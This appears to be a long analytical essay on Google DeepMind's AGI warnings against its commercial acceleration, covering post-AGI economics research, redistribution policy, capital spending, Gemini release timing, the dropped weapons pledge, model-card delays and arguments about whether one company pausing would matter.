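In 2025 the laboratory also advertised for a scientist to do some of this work, leading projects on how AGI would affect economics, law, health, education and machine consciousness, according to 404 Media's *Google DeepMind Is Hiring a 'Post-AGI' Research Scientist*. 404 Media objected that no leading laboratory had presented any evidence of being on the brink of AGI. This is a fair objection to treating AGI as certain, but it is a weak reason not to study AGI, because research that starts only once the evidence is conclusive would probably finish too late.

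Google DeepMind then sought a senior AI economist in November 2025 and a "Chief AGI Economist" in January 2026. Business Today's *Google DeepMind to study how economies function after AGI* quotes the January advertisement as calling the economy one of the "most critical and least understood" questions about a world after AGI. The economist would build simulations of post-AGI economies and question accepted ideas about scarcity and wealth. Google DeepMind's advertisement for a director of AGI economics used nearly the same wording, so it was probably for the same post. Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago, is now director of AGI economics.

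Google DeepMind also hired the Cambridge philosopher Henry Shevlin, starting in May 2026. He works on machine consciousness, relationships between people and AI, and "AGI readiness", according to Varsity's *Google DeepMind hires Cambridge academic for new ‘Philosopher’ role*. His duties include a programme on human flourishing (Shevlin, 2026), a subject close to what Hassabis had asked philosophers to study.

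On 16 September 2026 the company launched the DeepMind Institute, a forum where its own and outside researchers publish essays about AGI. Legg, Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, lead it. According to *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* (Curi, 2026), one of its aims is to make academic research accessible to the public. In their introduction on the institute's website, the three leaders wrote that "we urgently need interdisciplinary thinking" as AGI approaches.

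The essays represent their writers' views, not official Google positions, according to Infobae's *Google lanza el Instituto DeepMind para debatir sobre el futuro* (2026). The writers are therefore free to disagree with the company and each other, and a Google economist can recommend an expensive welfare programme on the Institute's site without committing Google to support the taxes that would pay for it.

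*How and when does AGI transform the economy?* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), published on 29 October, is the most substantial economic work. Imas, Koh and Legg argue that researchers have been watching the wrong thing. Imas explained in a summary that AI agents have improved exponentially while the wider economy looks "almost remarkably unchanged". He thinks this is partly because tests measure one agent working alone, whereas economies change when competing organisations put intelligence to use.

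The essay therefore separates competence, or skill at tasks such as coding, from coordination, or how well agents work together. An agent that writes excellent code is competent. A group of fifty such agents also needs coordination to divide up a project, catch one another's mistakes and deliver the result. Each has a threshold, and how the economy changes depends on which one AI crosses.

AI agents could change the size of companies. In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase explained that firms exist because employing people is often cheaper than negotiating every task on the market, and that they stop growing once managing more people costs more than buying the work from outside. If agents could coordinate cheaply enough, that limit would disappear, and a few enormous firms might do the work that thousands of firms do now. Imas and colleagues expect AI to affect wages before it affects employment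 or the structure of markets.

Their project defines levels of AI, including minimal AGI, by how each level transforms the economy. Ten months earlier, Legg had told Fry that he thought of AGI as a historical moment that would not necessarily revolutionise the world. The new definition is more useful to a finance ministry, but it can't give early warning, because the ministry would have to see the transformation to know which level AI had reached.

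### Ways to share the gains

Hassabis has said little about how distribution would work. In the TIME interview he described "radical abundance", in which AI helps make energy nearly free. Desalination could then provide plenty of water, and people might eventually mine asteroids. Perrigo replied that this didn't address inequality, because somebody would still own the asteroids, and land would remain finite. Hassabis conceded that people would probably still want power and that politics would have to deal with it. He argued that scarce resources are a major source of conflict and inequality, so abundance would solve one large part of the problem.

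Perrigo then objected that citizens in the West won democracy largely because they could withhold their labour and threaten to overthrow the state, and that AGI might take away both powers. Hassabis answered that societies might have to evolve towards something better than democracy, but he didn't know what. If Perrigo is right, a society would have to settle how to share the gains before AGI arrived, while workers could still bargain. Once nobody needed their work, they would have to rely on the goodwill of whoever owned the machines.

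In December 2025 Hassabis told Fry that a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, might be part of the answer, but he considered it an add-on to the present system. He was more interested in a form of direct democracy in which residents use credits to vote on local projects, such as a playground or a tennis court. People whose choices turned out well would get more influence in the next vote. This might improve local budgets, but it doesn't determine how much money goes into them, and it would give some citizens more votes than others.

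His colleagues have analysed more conventional policies. In a July 2026 essay, *Economic Policy for AGI*, Jacobs and Imas assess eleven of them by their effects on welfare and democratic agency, their feasibility, and whether they would still work if AI developed differently than expected. A research paper with the same title covers 24 measures and a range of futures, from mild disruption to an economy with no human labour. It recommends starting with a negative income tax, supported by targeted industrial policy, as the choice a government would be least likely to regret.

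A negative income tax pays people whose earnings fall below a set level. Suppose the level is $40,000 and the government pays half of any shortfall. Someone who earns nothing receives $20,000, while someone who earns $20,000 receives $10,000. The policy suits an uncertain future because it costs little when most people have work and grows automatically when people lose their jobs.

The difficulty is paying for it. Take ten workers who each earn $60,000, and suppose anyone who loses all their income receives $20,000. If five lose their income, the payments come to $100,000, which a one-third tax on the other five workers' wages would cover. If eight lose their income, the payments come to $160,000, but the remaining two workers earn only $120,000 between them. The money would have to come from somewhere else, most obviously the profits of companies that own or use the AI. The larger economy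 Legg describes would contain enough money, but a government would have to be able to tax it.

Most governments would find that hard, because few countries have large AI companies to tax, and a negative income tax in one country doesn't help people in another. Patel, in *Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, asked how countries outside the AI supply chain should get a share, and Hassabis's phrase "around the world" raises the same problem. The DeepMind Institute has published an essay on global benefit, and its launch material covered giving everyone a stake in AI-driven growth, according to *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026).

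An automated multi-agent system produced the paper's 24 assessments, so they may reflect the agents' built-in assumptions more than what people would do. The recommended policy is also the kind of add-on that Hassabis considered incomplete. It would keep people fed if wages collapsed but wouldn't change who owns AI.

### Purpose without work

Even generous payments would not ensure that the fourth condition is met. Hassabis told Fry that many people get their purpose from their jobs and providing for their families. When Fry asked Legg what a flourishing future would look like, he said he couldn't just answer that and that many more people needed to think about it.

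Unemployed people tend to report lower life satisfaction than their loss of income alone would explain. In German survey data, Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found in 2014 that long-term unemployed people became more satisfied when they reached retirement, although little else in their daily lives had changed. This suggests that much of their dissatisfaction came from failing to do what others expected. If so, people without jobs might cope better in an economy where hardly anyone was expected to work than in one where half the population still had jobs.

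Work may not disappear entirely. Imas told Patel that people would remain scarce after AGI, so services that people value partly because a human provides them would keep their price. Patel doubted that such services could be a large part of the economy. Legg told Fry something similar about influencers, whose followers care that a real person is behind the posts. He also thought plumbers would be safe for some time, because robots would have to match their skill and then their price. These examples leave open what work a tax lawyer laid off at fifty could do.

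By late October the Institute's site listed an essay called "What is work for?" and one by the philosopher Stephen Cave on "a new utopianism". These are at least a start on the philosophical work Hassabis asked for. He never said what a successful answer would look like, and a philosophy of how to live can't be finished by a deadline the way a tax law can.

### Who should do the preparing

When Hassabis admitted to Perrigo that he had spent little time on redistribution, he added that "the top economists" should be thinking hard about it. One can see this as proper modesty, since he is a scientist with no training in public finance and nobody elected him. A welfare state designed by Google would deserve suspicion, because the company would have an interest in low taxes on AI. In December he told Fry that he was spending more time on the question and that Legg was leading an internal effort.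 Since giving up daily management in August 2026, he has also helped to launch the Institute.

The less flattering view is that he was leaving governments to pay for supporting the workers replaced by Google's systems, while Google collected the revenue. He told Fry that his life's mission was to help the world bring AGI "safely over the line". The economic and social problems would come afterwards, and "maybe I can help in some way there". Leaving those problems until later fits badly with his own warning that institutions take years to build.

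He was right not to design the distribution himself, but a company should still help with the parts only it can do. Google knows which tasks its customers already give to Gemini and what its researchers expect the next models to do. Economists would find that information more useful than another appeal to take AGI seriously. The company could also say which taxes on its profits it would accept.

### What the labour market shows so far

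Legg told Fry that within a few years, a job that once needed 100 software engineers might need 20 with advanced AI tools, a forecast that could be checked against labour data. Each engineer would then be five times as productive. Employment would fall by 80 percent if demand for software stayed the same, but would not fall if demand grew fivefold. Legg's rule of thumb for other occupations is that advanced AI will be able to do at least part of any job a person can do remotely with an ordinary laptop.

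The best-known evidence of an effect on such jobs is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University published in August 2025. They used monthly records of millions of American workers from the payroll company ADP and sorted occupations by exposure to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 13 percent relative to the least exposed, even after the researchers accounted for anything that affected a whole firm. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

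Controlling for firm-wide shocks addresses the possibility that technology companies had a bad year, but it does not rule out causes that hit junior staff hardest within each firm, such as higher interest rates or the end of the post-pandemic hiring boom. The decline was also mainly in the number of jobs, with little change in pay. Imas and colleagues predict that wages will move before employment, so either young workers in 2025 were an exception or the theory needs correcting.

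Other studies of the same period found very little effect. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records, and ruled out average effects on earnings or hours larger than about 1 percent. In October 2025 the Budget Lab at Yale University found no discernible disruption in the American labour market as a whole. These results can all be true, because people in their early twenties in exposed jobs make up a small part of the workforce. In mid-2026 Imas also said he had seen no evidence that AI was driving job losses, according to *Google DeepMind Economist Warns of an AI ‘Cascade Effect’ on Jobs* (2026).

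Slow adoption may explain part of this. The share of firms that told the US Census Bureau they used AI to produce goods or services rose from under 4 percent in September 2023 to about 9 percent in the summer of 2025. The bureau later widened the question to cover any business function, so newer figures are not directly comparable. The survey also counts each firm that uses AI equally, regardless of its size or how much it uses AI.

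These figures cannot establish what AGI would do, because they measure weaker tools used by firms that are still learning how to use them. If Imas and colleagues are right about thresholds, the economy could look normal until shortly before it changed. But it would also look normal if no transformation were coming, so testing their theory requires the separate measurements of coordination that they ask for.

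Imas worries that firms could cut jobs for reasons unrelated to AI's abilities. Investors might come to see any firm that isn't laying people off as slow to adopt AI, and firms might then cut staff to look modern, even if the cuts left them worse off. Warnings from AI leaders could strengthen that belief. Company boards also heard the provocative words Hassabis chose to push governments and economists to act faster.

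The data can also show whether existing protections reach the first people who need them. In the United States, unemployment insurance depends on past earnings, so if AI is eliminating entry-level jobs, a graduate who never gets a first job will usually not qualify.

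## How Google accelerated while its leaders gave the warning

Hassabis and Legg gave their warnings while helping to lead one of the companies building AGI. The company sped up by some measures but not others. Between 2024 and 2026, its spending rose enormously, it released flagship models at about the same rate as before, and its research probably got faster, though outsiders can't determine by how much.

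### Spending

Capital spending is what a company pays for long-lived assets, which for Alphabet are now mainly servers and data centres. The figures for 2023 to 2025 come from Alphabet's annual results, and the 2026 figure comes from its latest spending plan.

| Year | Alphabet's capital spending | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $32.3 billion | – |
| 2024 | $52.5 billion | up 63 percent |
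| 2025 | $91.4 billion | up 74 percent |
| 2026 (plan) | $195–205 billion | up 113 to 124 percent |

Alphabet raised its 2026 spending plan in July from about $190 billion and left it unchanged in October, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter*. Its chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, expects another significant increase in 2027. The company's spending plans have tended to grow. In February 2025 it expected to spend about $75 billion that year, and it spent a fifth more.

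In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet spent $51.4 billion, according to ABC Color's *Alphabet gana 200.855 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026). That is nearly as much as in all of 2024, and about 40 percent of the quarter's revenue. Free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital spending, was minus $9.1 billion. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* reports that this was the second negative quarter in a row, and that Alphabet borrowed $28.7 billion and sold $12.4 billion of new shares during it. Alphabet's filing also lists $1.08 trillion of commitments stretching past 2031, according to Rijo's *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (2026). Slowing down would therefore cost Alphabet more now than when Hassabis spoke to Perrigo.

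These sums overstate what Google spends on the pursuit of AGI. The same data centres run Search and YouTube and serve cloud customers, whose payments doubled in a year to $30.7 billion in the third quarter. Alphabet does not publish the cost of training Gemini. But capital spending leaves out Google's investments in other AI companies, including funding that helps Anthropic, a rival, develop frontier models faster. Google plans to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic, $10 billion of it in April 2026 and the rest if Anthropic meets performance milestones, according to Engadget's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down*.

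### Releases

The table gives the date Google first announced each main Gemini model, including those that only a few people could use at first.

| Model | Announced | Days since the previous model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 | 6 December 2023 | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15 February 2024 | 71 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11 December 2024 | 300 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 104 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 238 |
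| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 93 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026 | 223 |

The first three intervals average 158 days and the last three 185, so by this count Google slowed down slightly. But the gaps between whole-number generations shrank from 371 days to 342 and then to 316, so by that count it sped up. Neither trend is strong, and version numbers are partly a marketing decision.

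Google intended to go faster. It had promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June 2026, about four months after 3.1 Pro, but delayed it. Smaller models did come quickly. In July Google replaced Gemini 3.5 Flash with 3.6 Flash and announced two other models, according to InternetUA's *Google знову відклала Gemini 3.5 Pro* (2026). The new Flash scored 49 percent on a coding test, up from its predecessor's 37 percent. Gemini 4 Carbon followed on 28 October, four weeks after Argon's announcement.

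### Research

Google's best-known measure of how fast it works is the share of new code that AI writes and engineers then review and accept. Pichai put that share at more than a quarter in October 2024, well over 30 percent in April 2025 and 75 percent in April 2026. No outsider has checked Google's figures.

The figures also depend heavily on how AI's share of code is counted. In June 2024, four months before Pichai's first figure, Google's researchers wrote that AI completed about half of all code characters, based on a comparison of accepted suggestions with what engineers typed by hand. A higher share also doesn't make work faster by the same amount, since typing is a small part of an engineer's job. In June 2025, when AI was writing over 30 percent of new code, Pichai told the podcaster Lex Fridman that Google estimated engineering speed had risen by about 10 percent.

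When Google released Argon more widely, it said that teams using the model in its coding tool, Antigravity, had increased code submissions by AI agents by more than 35 percent. Rollbacks, in which engineers withdraw a change that caused trouble, fell by almost a third, according to The News International's *Google’s flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon is here*. The drop suggests that the extra code was not simply worse, although Google chose which figures to publish at a product launch.

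There is less evidence on the speed of AI research itself. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, an agent that searches for better algorithms, had cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. The saving was small, but it was an example of AI speeding up AI development. A month earlier, Hassabis had told Perrigo that an automated researcher that could contribute meaningfully to the field was "a few years away". Outsiders also see less of the laboratory's work than they once did. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun delaying some papers on generative AI by six months for competitive reasons.

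Google has reorganised its researchers for speed more than once. When Pichai moved all model building into Google DeepMind in April 2024, he said it was "to accelerate this progress", TipRanks reported. In August 2026 Google became a founding investor in Discovery Loop, the new company of its departing chief scientist, Jeff Dean. According to Engadget, the company aims to build AI models that improve themselves with little or no human help. Hassabis had told Perrigo that this kind of system would be hard to restrain.

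### Brin's memo

Sergey Brin, who founded Google with Larry Page and still holds a large share of its votes, had come out of retirement to work on Gemini. In late February 2025 he wrote to the Gemini teams that "the final race to A.G.I. is afoot", *The New York Times* reported. He thought Google had all the ingredients to win but had to "turbocharge" its efforts. He recommended being in the office at least every weekday and called 60 hours a week the "sweet spot" of productivity. According to *The Verge*, he also complained that Google was building "nanny products" overrun with filters, and wanted it to trust its users.

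The memo did not change Google's official policy, which required three days a week in the office. Brin gave competition as his reason. His remark about filters probably concerned chatbots that refused harmless questions, and a company can relax those refusals without weakening its safeguards against people using its models for weapons or cyber attacks. But Brin asked for faster research and fewer restrictions in the same month that Hassabis told Axios he hoped the world would agree in time on how to govern AGI.

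Some staff were still working at that pace in 2026. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, quotes a DeepMind engineer who had been "pushing 60-hour weeks for quite a long time" and said that people were burning out. The engineer described Brin as hands-on but could not recall seeing Hassabis walk around the Gemini area. Google replied that Hassabis was often in the London office and regularly visited the Mountain View headquarters. The engineer was anonymous and one of only four current and former employees Nolan interviewed, so the account is evidence of how some staff experienced the race but doesn't establish how much it sped up their work.

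### The weapons pledge

In 2018, after staff protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue. The list included weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. Google deleted the list on 4 February 2025. In the accompanying post, Hassabis and James Manyika argued that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that "democracies should lead in AI development".

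When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Hassabis obtained a commitment that Google would never use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. In April 2025, Perrigo asked him whether he had compromised on this for the chance to build AGI. "No, I don't think so," he answered. He said the world had become much more dangerous and nobody could take the victory of democratic values for granted, and he cited the spread of capable open models. Google would therefore, he said, concentrate on work it was uniquely suited to, such as cyber defence and biosecurity, where he thought it had a moral duty to help.

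Hassabis also said that "nothing's changed about our principles", because Google still required the benefits to substantially outweigh the risk of harm. He is half right, since the 2018 document contained that test too, but it also excluded some uses regardless of their benefits. Without those exclusions, a weapon could pass the test if its benefits were large enough.

His examples were also narrower than the deal Google later made with the Pentagon. In April 2026, the company agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose, according to Nolan. More than 580 employees asked Pichai to reconsider, citing autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Alex Turner, who had worked on the laboratory's AI safety team for more than two years, resigned in June over the deal. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon signed similar contracts. Anthropic kept its restrictions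 on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk and ordered the military to stop using its products.

Deleting the pledge didn't speed up any model, but it is relevant to the warning because Google could have kept this restraint without anyone else's agreement. Google gave competition as one reason for dropping it. The treatment of Anthropic shows that keeping it would have hurt Google.

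### The missing documents for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to paying subscribers on 25 March 2025 and opened it to free users within days. It published no model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Tulsee Doshi, who led Gemini's product team, told *TechCrunch* that the release was experimental, and that Google had tested the model for safety and would publish the card when the model became generally available.

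Google published a six-page model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April, 22 days after the model's release. Until then, the public had been able to use the company's strongest model without seeing any official account of its risks. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington nonprofit, called the card "meager". Google added details at the end of April and published a full technical report in the summer. That report, *Gemini 2.5* (Gemini Team, Google, 2025), calls 2.5 Pro "our most capable model yet".

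On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking an international promise, in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. Google had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, agreeing to report publicly on its models' abilities and risks and to explain how far outsiders such as governments took part in testing. The parliamentarians wrote that the release "sets a dangerous precedent". Google told *TIME* that it was honouring its commitments and that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had examined the model. It also confirmed that the institute had received the model only after the release.

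The dispute depends partly on when a release counts as deployment. If an experimental release doesn't count, Google had until general availability in June to publish a model card, and it published the first one well before then. But the experimental label made no difference to people using the model or trying to misuse it. The critics have the better argument, since a developer could otherwise postpone its duties indefinitely by calling every model experimental. However, they had shown only that outsiders could not tell whether the model was dangerous or untested.

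Google has since narrowed this gap. It published a safety report on Gemini 3 Pro the same month it released the model. In October 2026, it published its report on Argon the day it released the model to the paying public, although a small group had already been using it for two weeks.

### Delayed and restricted models

Google has also held models back, for several reasons. It announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra in December 2023 and released it two months later, after what it described as extensive safety checks and further tuning. In February 2024 it stopped Gemini from generating images of people, mainly for reasons of quality and reputation, because the program had been producing historically inaccurate ones. It took about six months to restore the feature for some users.

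| Model | What Google did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Released it two months after announcing it | Safety checks and tuning |
| Gemini 3.5 Pro | Promised it for June 2026 and abandoned it in September | Testing and readiness; no safety reason |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | Limited it to selected partners and governments in July 2026 | Risk of misuse |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gave it first to vetted testers for two weeks from 30 September 2026 | Risk of misuse and unfinished safeguards |

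Google delayed Gemini 3.5 Pro the longest, but this delay is the weakest evidence of caution, because Bloomberg reported that the model fell short at coding, according to Business Today's *Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro delayed; Performance falls short of expectations*. In late June Google had added more programming examples to the training data, but the improvement was disappointing and it restarted training. Google said only that it was testing the model with partners and, in July, that it would launch the model "as soon as it's ready", according to 9to5Google's *What Google has teased about Gemini 4* (2026). In the same announcement, Google called its work on Gemini 4 its "most ambitious pre-training run yet".

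DeepMind engineers who spoke to Nolan also blamed coding. One said that since the summer of 2025 Google had been preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat, while rivals moved ahead on coding and agents. That April, Hassabis had told Perrigo that Anthropic focused mostly on coding while his laboratory had been "doing more science things". A Google spokesperson admitted to Nolan that the company needed to improve in coding and agents.

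In August the analysis firm SemiAnalysis claimed that Google might already have shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro, and ranked Google eighth among AI laboratories on a widely used index of model performance, according to 凤凰网's *消息称谷歌已搁置发布Gemini 3.5 Pro AI模型* (2026). Google said then that the model was still in testing, but it abandoned the release the following month. Alphabet's shares had fallen about 4 percent on 16 July over the delay. The episode shows that Google will hold back a flagship model for months if it isn't good enough, despite a fall in its share price.

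Google said it restricted the two models for safety reasons. InternetUA reports that Google limited Flash Cyber, which finds weaknesses in software, to a pilot project because attackers could use the same capability. For Argon, Google also took part in a voluntary US process that gives the government access to powerful models before release, according to BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks*. Kavukcuoglu wrote that releasing such capabilities safely "requires a phased approach".

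The restricted phase lasted 13 days. Developers, businesses and paying subscribers then got the model, while free users still had to wait, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*. Google's introductory price, which it planned to double at the end of November, suggests it was eager to win customers back. The version with specialised cyber abilities remained limited to vetted defenders, a group Google was expanding by hundreds. This restriction was more substantial than the first because it had no end date.

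The thirteen-day delay was short compared with the two-month wait for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a far less capable model. The comparison is a little unfair, since Google may do most of its safety testing before it announces a model, and it now has better testing tools. Still, none of the 2026 episodes shows Google withholding a finished flagship model from paying customers for months solely for safety reasons.

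### What the reorganisation changed

Hassabis gave up daily management on 5 August 2026, during the trouble over 3.5 Pro. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) called the change the biggest overhaul of AI executives since OpenAI briefly removed Sam Altman in 2023, and linked it to delayed models, departing researchers and pressure from competitors. In one week in June, Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, had left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis, had left for Anthropic.

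Pichai wrote in his note to staff that "we have to accelerate all this work" and that there had never been a more important moment to shape the future of AGI. Hassabis would put his full attention on "actively shaping the future of AGI". Kavukcuoglu, who took over the laboratory, responded in a post that Engadget reproduced, promising to "double down on our Gemini models".

On a favourable reading, Hassabis's new posts let him promote the warning full time. Pichai noted that Hassabis had already been spending much of his time outside the company. Running a laboratory in a race left him less time to persuade governments, and a chief executive whose flagship model is late is poorly placed to argue for caution. In *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*, Peers described Hassabis as "elevated" to his new posts. Hassabis told staff that AGI felt "close at hand", and six weeks later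 he helped to launch the DeepMind Institute.

The other reading is that the person who doubted society was ready lost the power to act on that doubt. Before August he ran the laboratory and could have ordered it to wait, but now he advises people who can ignore him. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that power was moving from London to Mountain View and that the laboratory was losing some of its independence. Google disputed this and said that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. Nolan also reported that Dean, explaining his departure, told *The New York Times* that working outside a public company would leave his team free to make decisions that weren't purely in the company's financial interest.

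How much authority the warning lost depends on how much Hassabis had and how he used it. In his farewell note he wrote that Gemini had been in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and the other leaders "for a while", and an engineer told Nolan that reporting lines had been moving away from him for some time. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card while he was chief executive, and he publicly defended the end of the weapons pledge. He hardly called for restraint in his note either, writing that "we have all the ingredients to lead from here", almost the words Brin had used in his memo. If he rarely used his authority to slow anything down, giving it up did little to reduce the company's restraint.

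His speeches since August fit both readings, because he could give them with or without power at Google. Argon's restricted release doesn't settle the matter either, since Kavukcuoglu announced it and Google has not said what part Hassabis played. Better evidence would be a written right for the chair to delay a release, a budget and staff for his AGI work, or Google submitting its models to the kind of testing body he proposed in July. The best evidence would be a case in which he advised Google to delay a launch it had already scheduled. If the company published his advice and its reasons for following or rejecting it, outsiders could judge how much power his new post gives him.

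## Whether the warning and the acceleration are consistent

Hassabis can believe that society is not ready for AGI and still work on AGI without contradicting himself, because one is a belief and the other is an activity. To accuse him of inconsistency, a critic needs an argument that connects the belief to the work.

### The argument for slowing down

The argument has four premises:

1. Society is not ready for AGI.
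2. If AGI arrives before society is ready, it risks causing severe harm.
3. Google's work brings AGI nearer.
4. Anyone who believes all this should slow down, unless something outweighs the harm.

Hassabis himself accepts that haste adds to the danger. In February 2025 he told Axios that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep safe. In a January 2026 session with Amodei at Davos, published by the World Economic Forum, he called technical safety "a very tractable problem if we have the time and space", but said it would be much harder if separate projects raced each other.

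In the same session the moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, asked him about Google's recovery against OpenAI. He credited intensity, focus and a start-up mentality, and said the laboratory was getting used to shipping models into products "more and more quickly". Later he said it might be good to have "a slightly slower pace than we're currently predicting", so that people could get this right "societally". He added that slowing down would require coordination.

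Hassabis no longer runs the laboratory, but most of the defences below date from when he did and was defending his own decisions.

### If others would build AGI anyway

Hassabis told Axios in the same 2025 interview that powerful agents "are going to be built, because they'll be more useful", economically and scientifically. If that is also true of AGI, Google's work makes little difference to when it arrives, and the third premise is false.

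If Google alone paused and its closest rival's speed didn't change, AGI would be delayed by no more than Google's lead over that rival or the length of the pause, whichever is shorter. For example, using invented numbers, suppose Google would reach AGI in 36 months and the rival in 39. If Google stops for twelve months and then continues at its old speed, it gets there in month 48. The rival still gets there in month 39, so the world has AGI three months later than it would have without the pause.

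However, the rival's speed might well change if Google paused. Other developers would feel less pressure to release models and would have fewer of Google's ideas to borrow, which could slow them down. But they might speed up if Google's researchers and customers moved to them. The table shows the delay from a twelve-month pause under each assumption.

| Closest rival's position | Rival's speed unchanged | Rival 10 percent slower during the pause | Rival 10 percent faster during the pause |
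|---|---|---|---|
| Level with Google or ahead | None | 1.2 months | AGI comes 1.2 months sooner |
| 3 months behind | 3 months | 4.2 months | 1.8 months |
| 12 months behind | 12 months | 12 months | 10.8 months |
| 24 months behind | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |

If the rival that is three months behind stayed 10 percent slower all the way to AGI, it would need about 43 months instead of 39, and the delay would grow to more than seven months. The three-month limit therefore holds only if rivals do not react to what Google does.

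Google's rivals have responded to its progress so far. OpenAI declared a "code red" because of it, according to Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* (2026). Google also directly speeds up at least one rival, Anthropic, by investing in it. Since it funds some of its rivals' progress, it can't assume that all of that progress would happen regardless of what Google does.

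Google's position in late 2026 also strengthens the defence. In the newsletter essay *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto argued that OpenAI and Anthropic dominated the frontier and that others would struggle to catch up. If he is right, the table's first row applies, and a pause by Google alone would delay AGI little, if at all.

Some critics would reject the defence even then. A chemical company that sells poison to a murderer can't excuse itself by saying that the shop next door would have sold it. Hassabis could reply that he is not helping anyone to do wrong, and that what matters is what happens to people. On that view, the defence depends entirely on numbers he has never given.

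### What one company's pause would achieve

If Google's work does bring AGI nearer, Hassabis could still deny the fourth premise by arguing that slowing down alone would help nobody. At Davos he said that even if one company, one nation or the whole West stopped, "it's no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards.

Hassabis had made a similar argument about the March 2023 open letter that asked developers to pause training the most powerful models for six months. He refused to sign it, objecting that only the signatories would have stopped and that nobody would have monitored them. He also thought a very long moratorium could backfire, because chips and data centres would keep improving in the meantime. He reasoned that far more people would then be able to afford to train a dangerous system and join the race when the moratorium ended.

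The point about chips is a serious objection to a ten-year moratorium that restricts only training. It is much weaker against a one-year pause, or one that also limits computing power. It also applies to a pause that every developer joins, yet in January 2026 Hassabis said he would probably advocate one. He may have changed his mind, or he may think that the benefits of joint research during the pause would outweigh that drawback.

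Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*, a newsletter article from the week of Davos, described the heads of AI labs as trapped in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would prefer a general slowdown but none will slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) used the same comparison in July. In a prisoner's dilemma, though, each side does better by racing whatever the others do, so Google would keep going even if all its rivals had stopped. If a company would stop once the others did, game theorists would call its situation an assurance game. The invented scores below show the difference, with higher numbers being better for Google.

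| Google's choice | If rivals slow down | If rivals race |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 4 | 1 |
| Race, in a prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 2 |
| Race, in an assurance game | 3 | 2 |

In an assurance game, Google's best choice is to do whatever its rivals do. It needs good evidence that they have slowed down, and they need the same evidence about Google. No company can produce a worldwide agreement by itself, but any company can say publicly what it would do if others slowed down and let outsiders check its work. A company loses little by taking these steps if rivals refuse, so the futility of pausing alone is not a good reason to skip them.

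Competition law is an obstacle to the next step. Companies that agree to limit what they produce may break antitrust rules, and it was unclear in September whether regulators would let AI developers coordinate their pace, according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. A company doesn't need its rivals' agreement to let inspectors in.

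China is the other obstacle to slowing down. When Amodei said at Davos that he wished for Hassabis's longer timeline, Minton Beddoes told him, "Well, you could just slow down." Amodei answered that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that an agreement with them would be very hard to enforce. If the United States stopped selling them advanced chips, he said, the remaining competition would be between him and Hassabis, which he was "very confident that we can work out".

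### Influence over how AGI is built

Google's leaders also argue that someone responsible has to be at the frontier. Hassabis and Manyika applied this argument to countries in February 2025, when they wrote that democracies should lead in AI. Under this defence, Google does bring AGI nearer, but its influence over the result outweighs the harm.

Hassabis's July 2026 essay shows how such influence might work. Under his plan, a developer would count as a "Frontier Lab", and so have a say in the first tests, only while its models met certain benchmarks. A company that slowed down and fell below them would presumably lose that say.

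Amodei has a similar view of his own company's position. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that when many actors can build powerful AI, how they build it "matters enormously". His example was whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong.

Every leading laboratory can make this argument about itself, and if they all act on it, they race harder. The argument also justifies a developer's speed only if the developer uses its position to obtain something its rivals would not have provided anyway. Google can point to Hassabis's proposal for a standards body. But Anthropic, not Google, was the first to promise outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and OpenAI followed.

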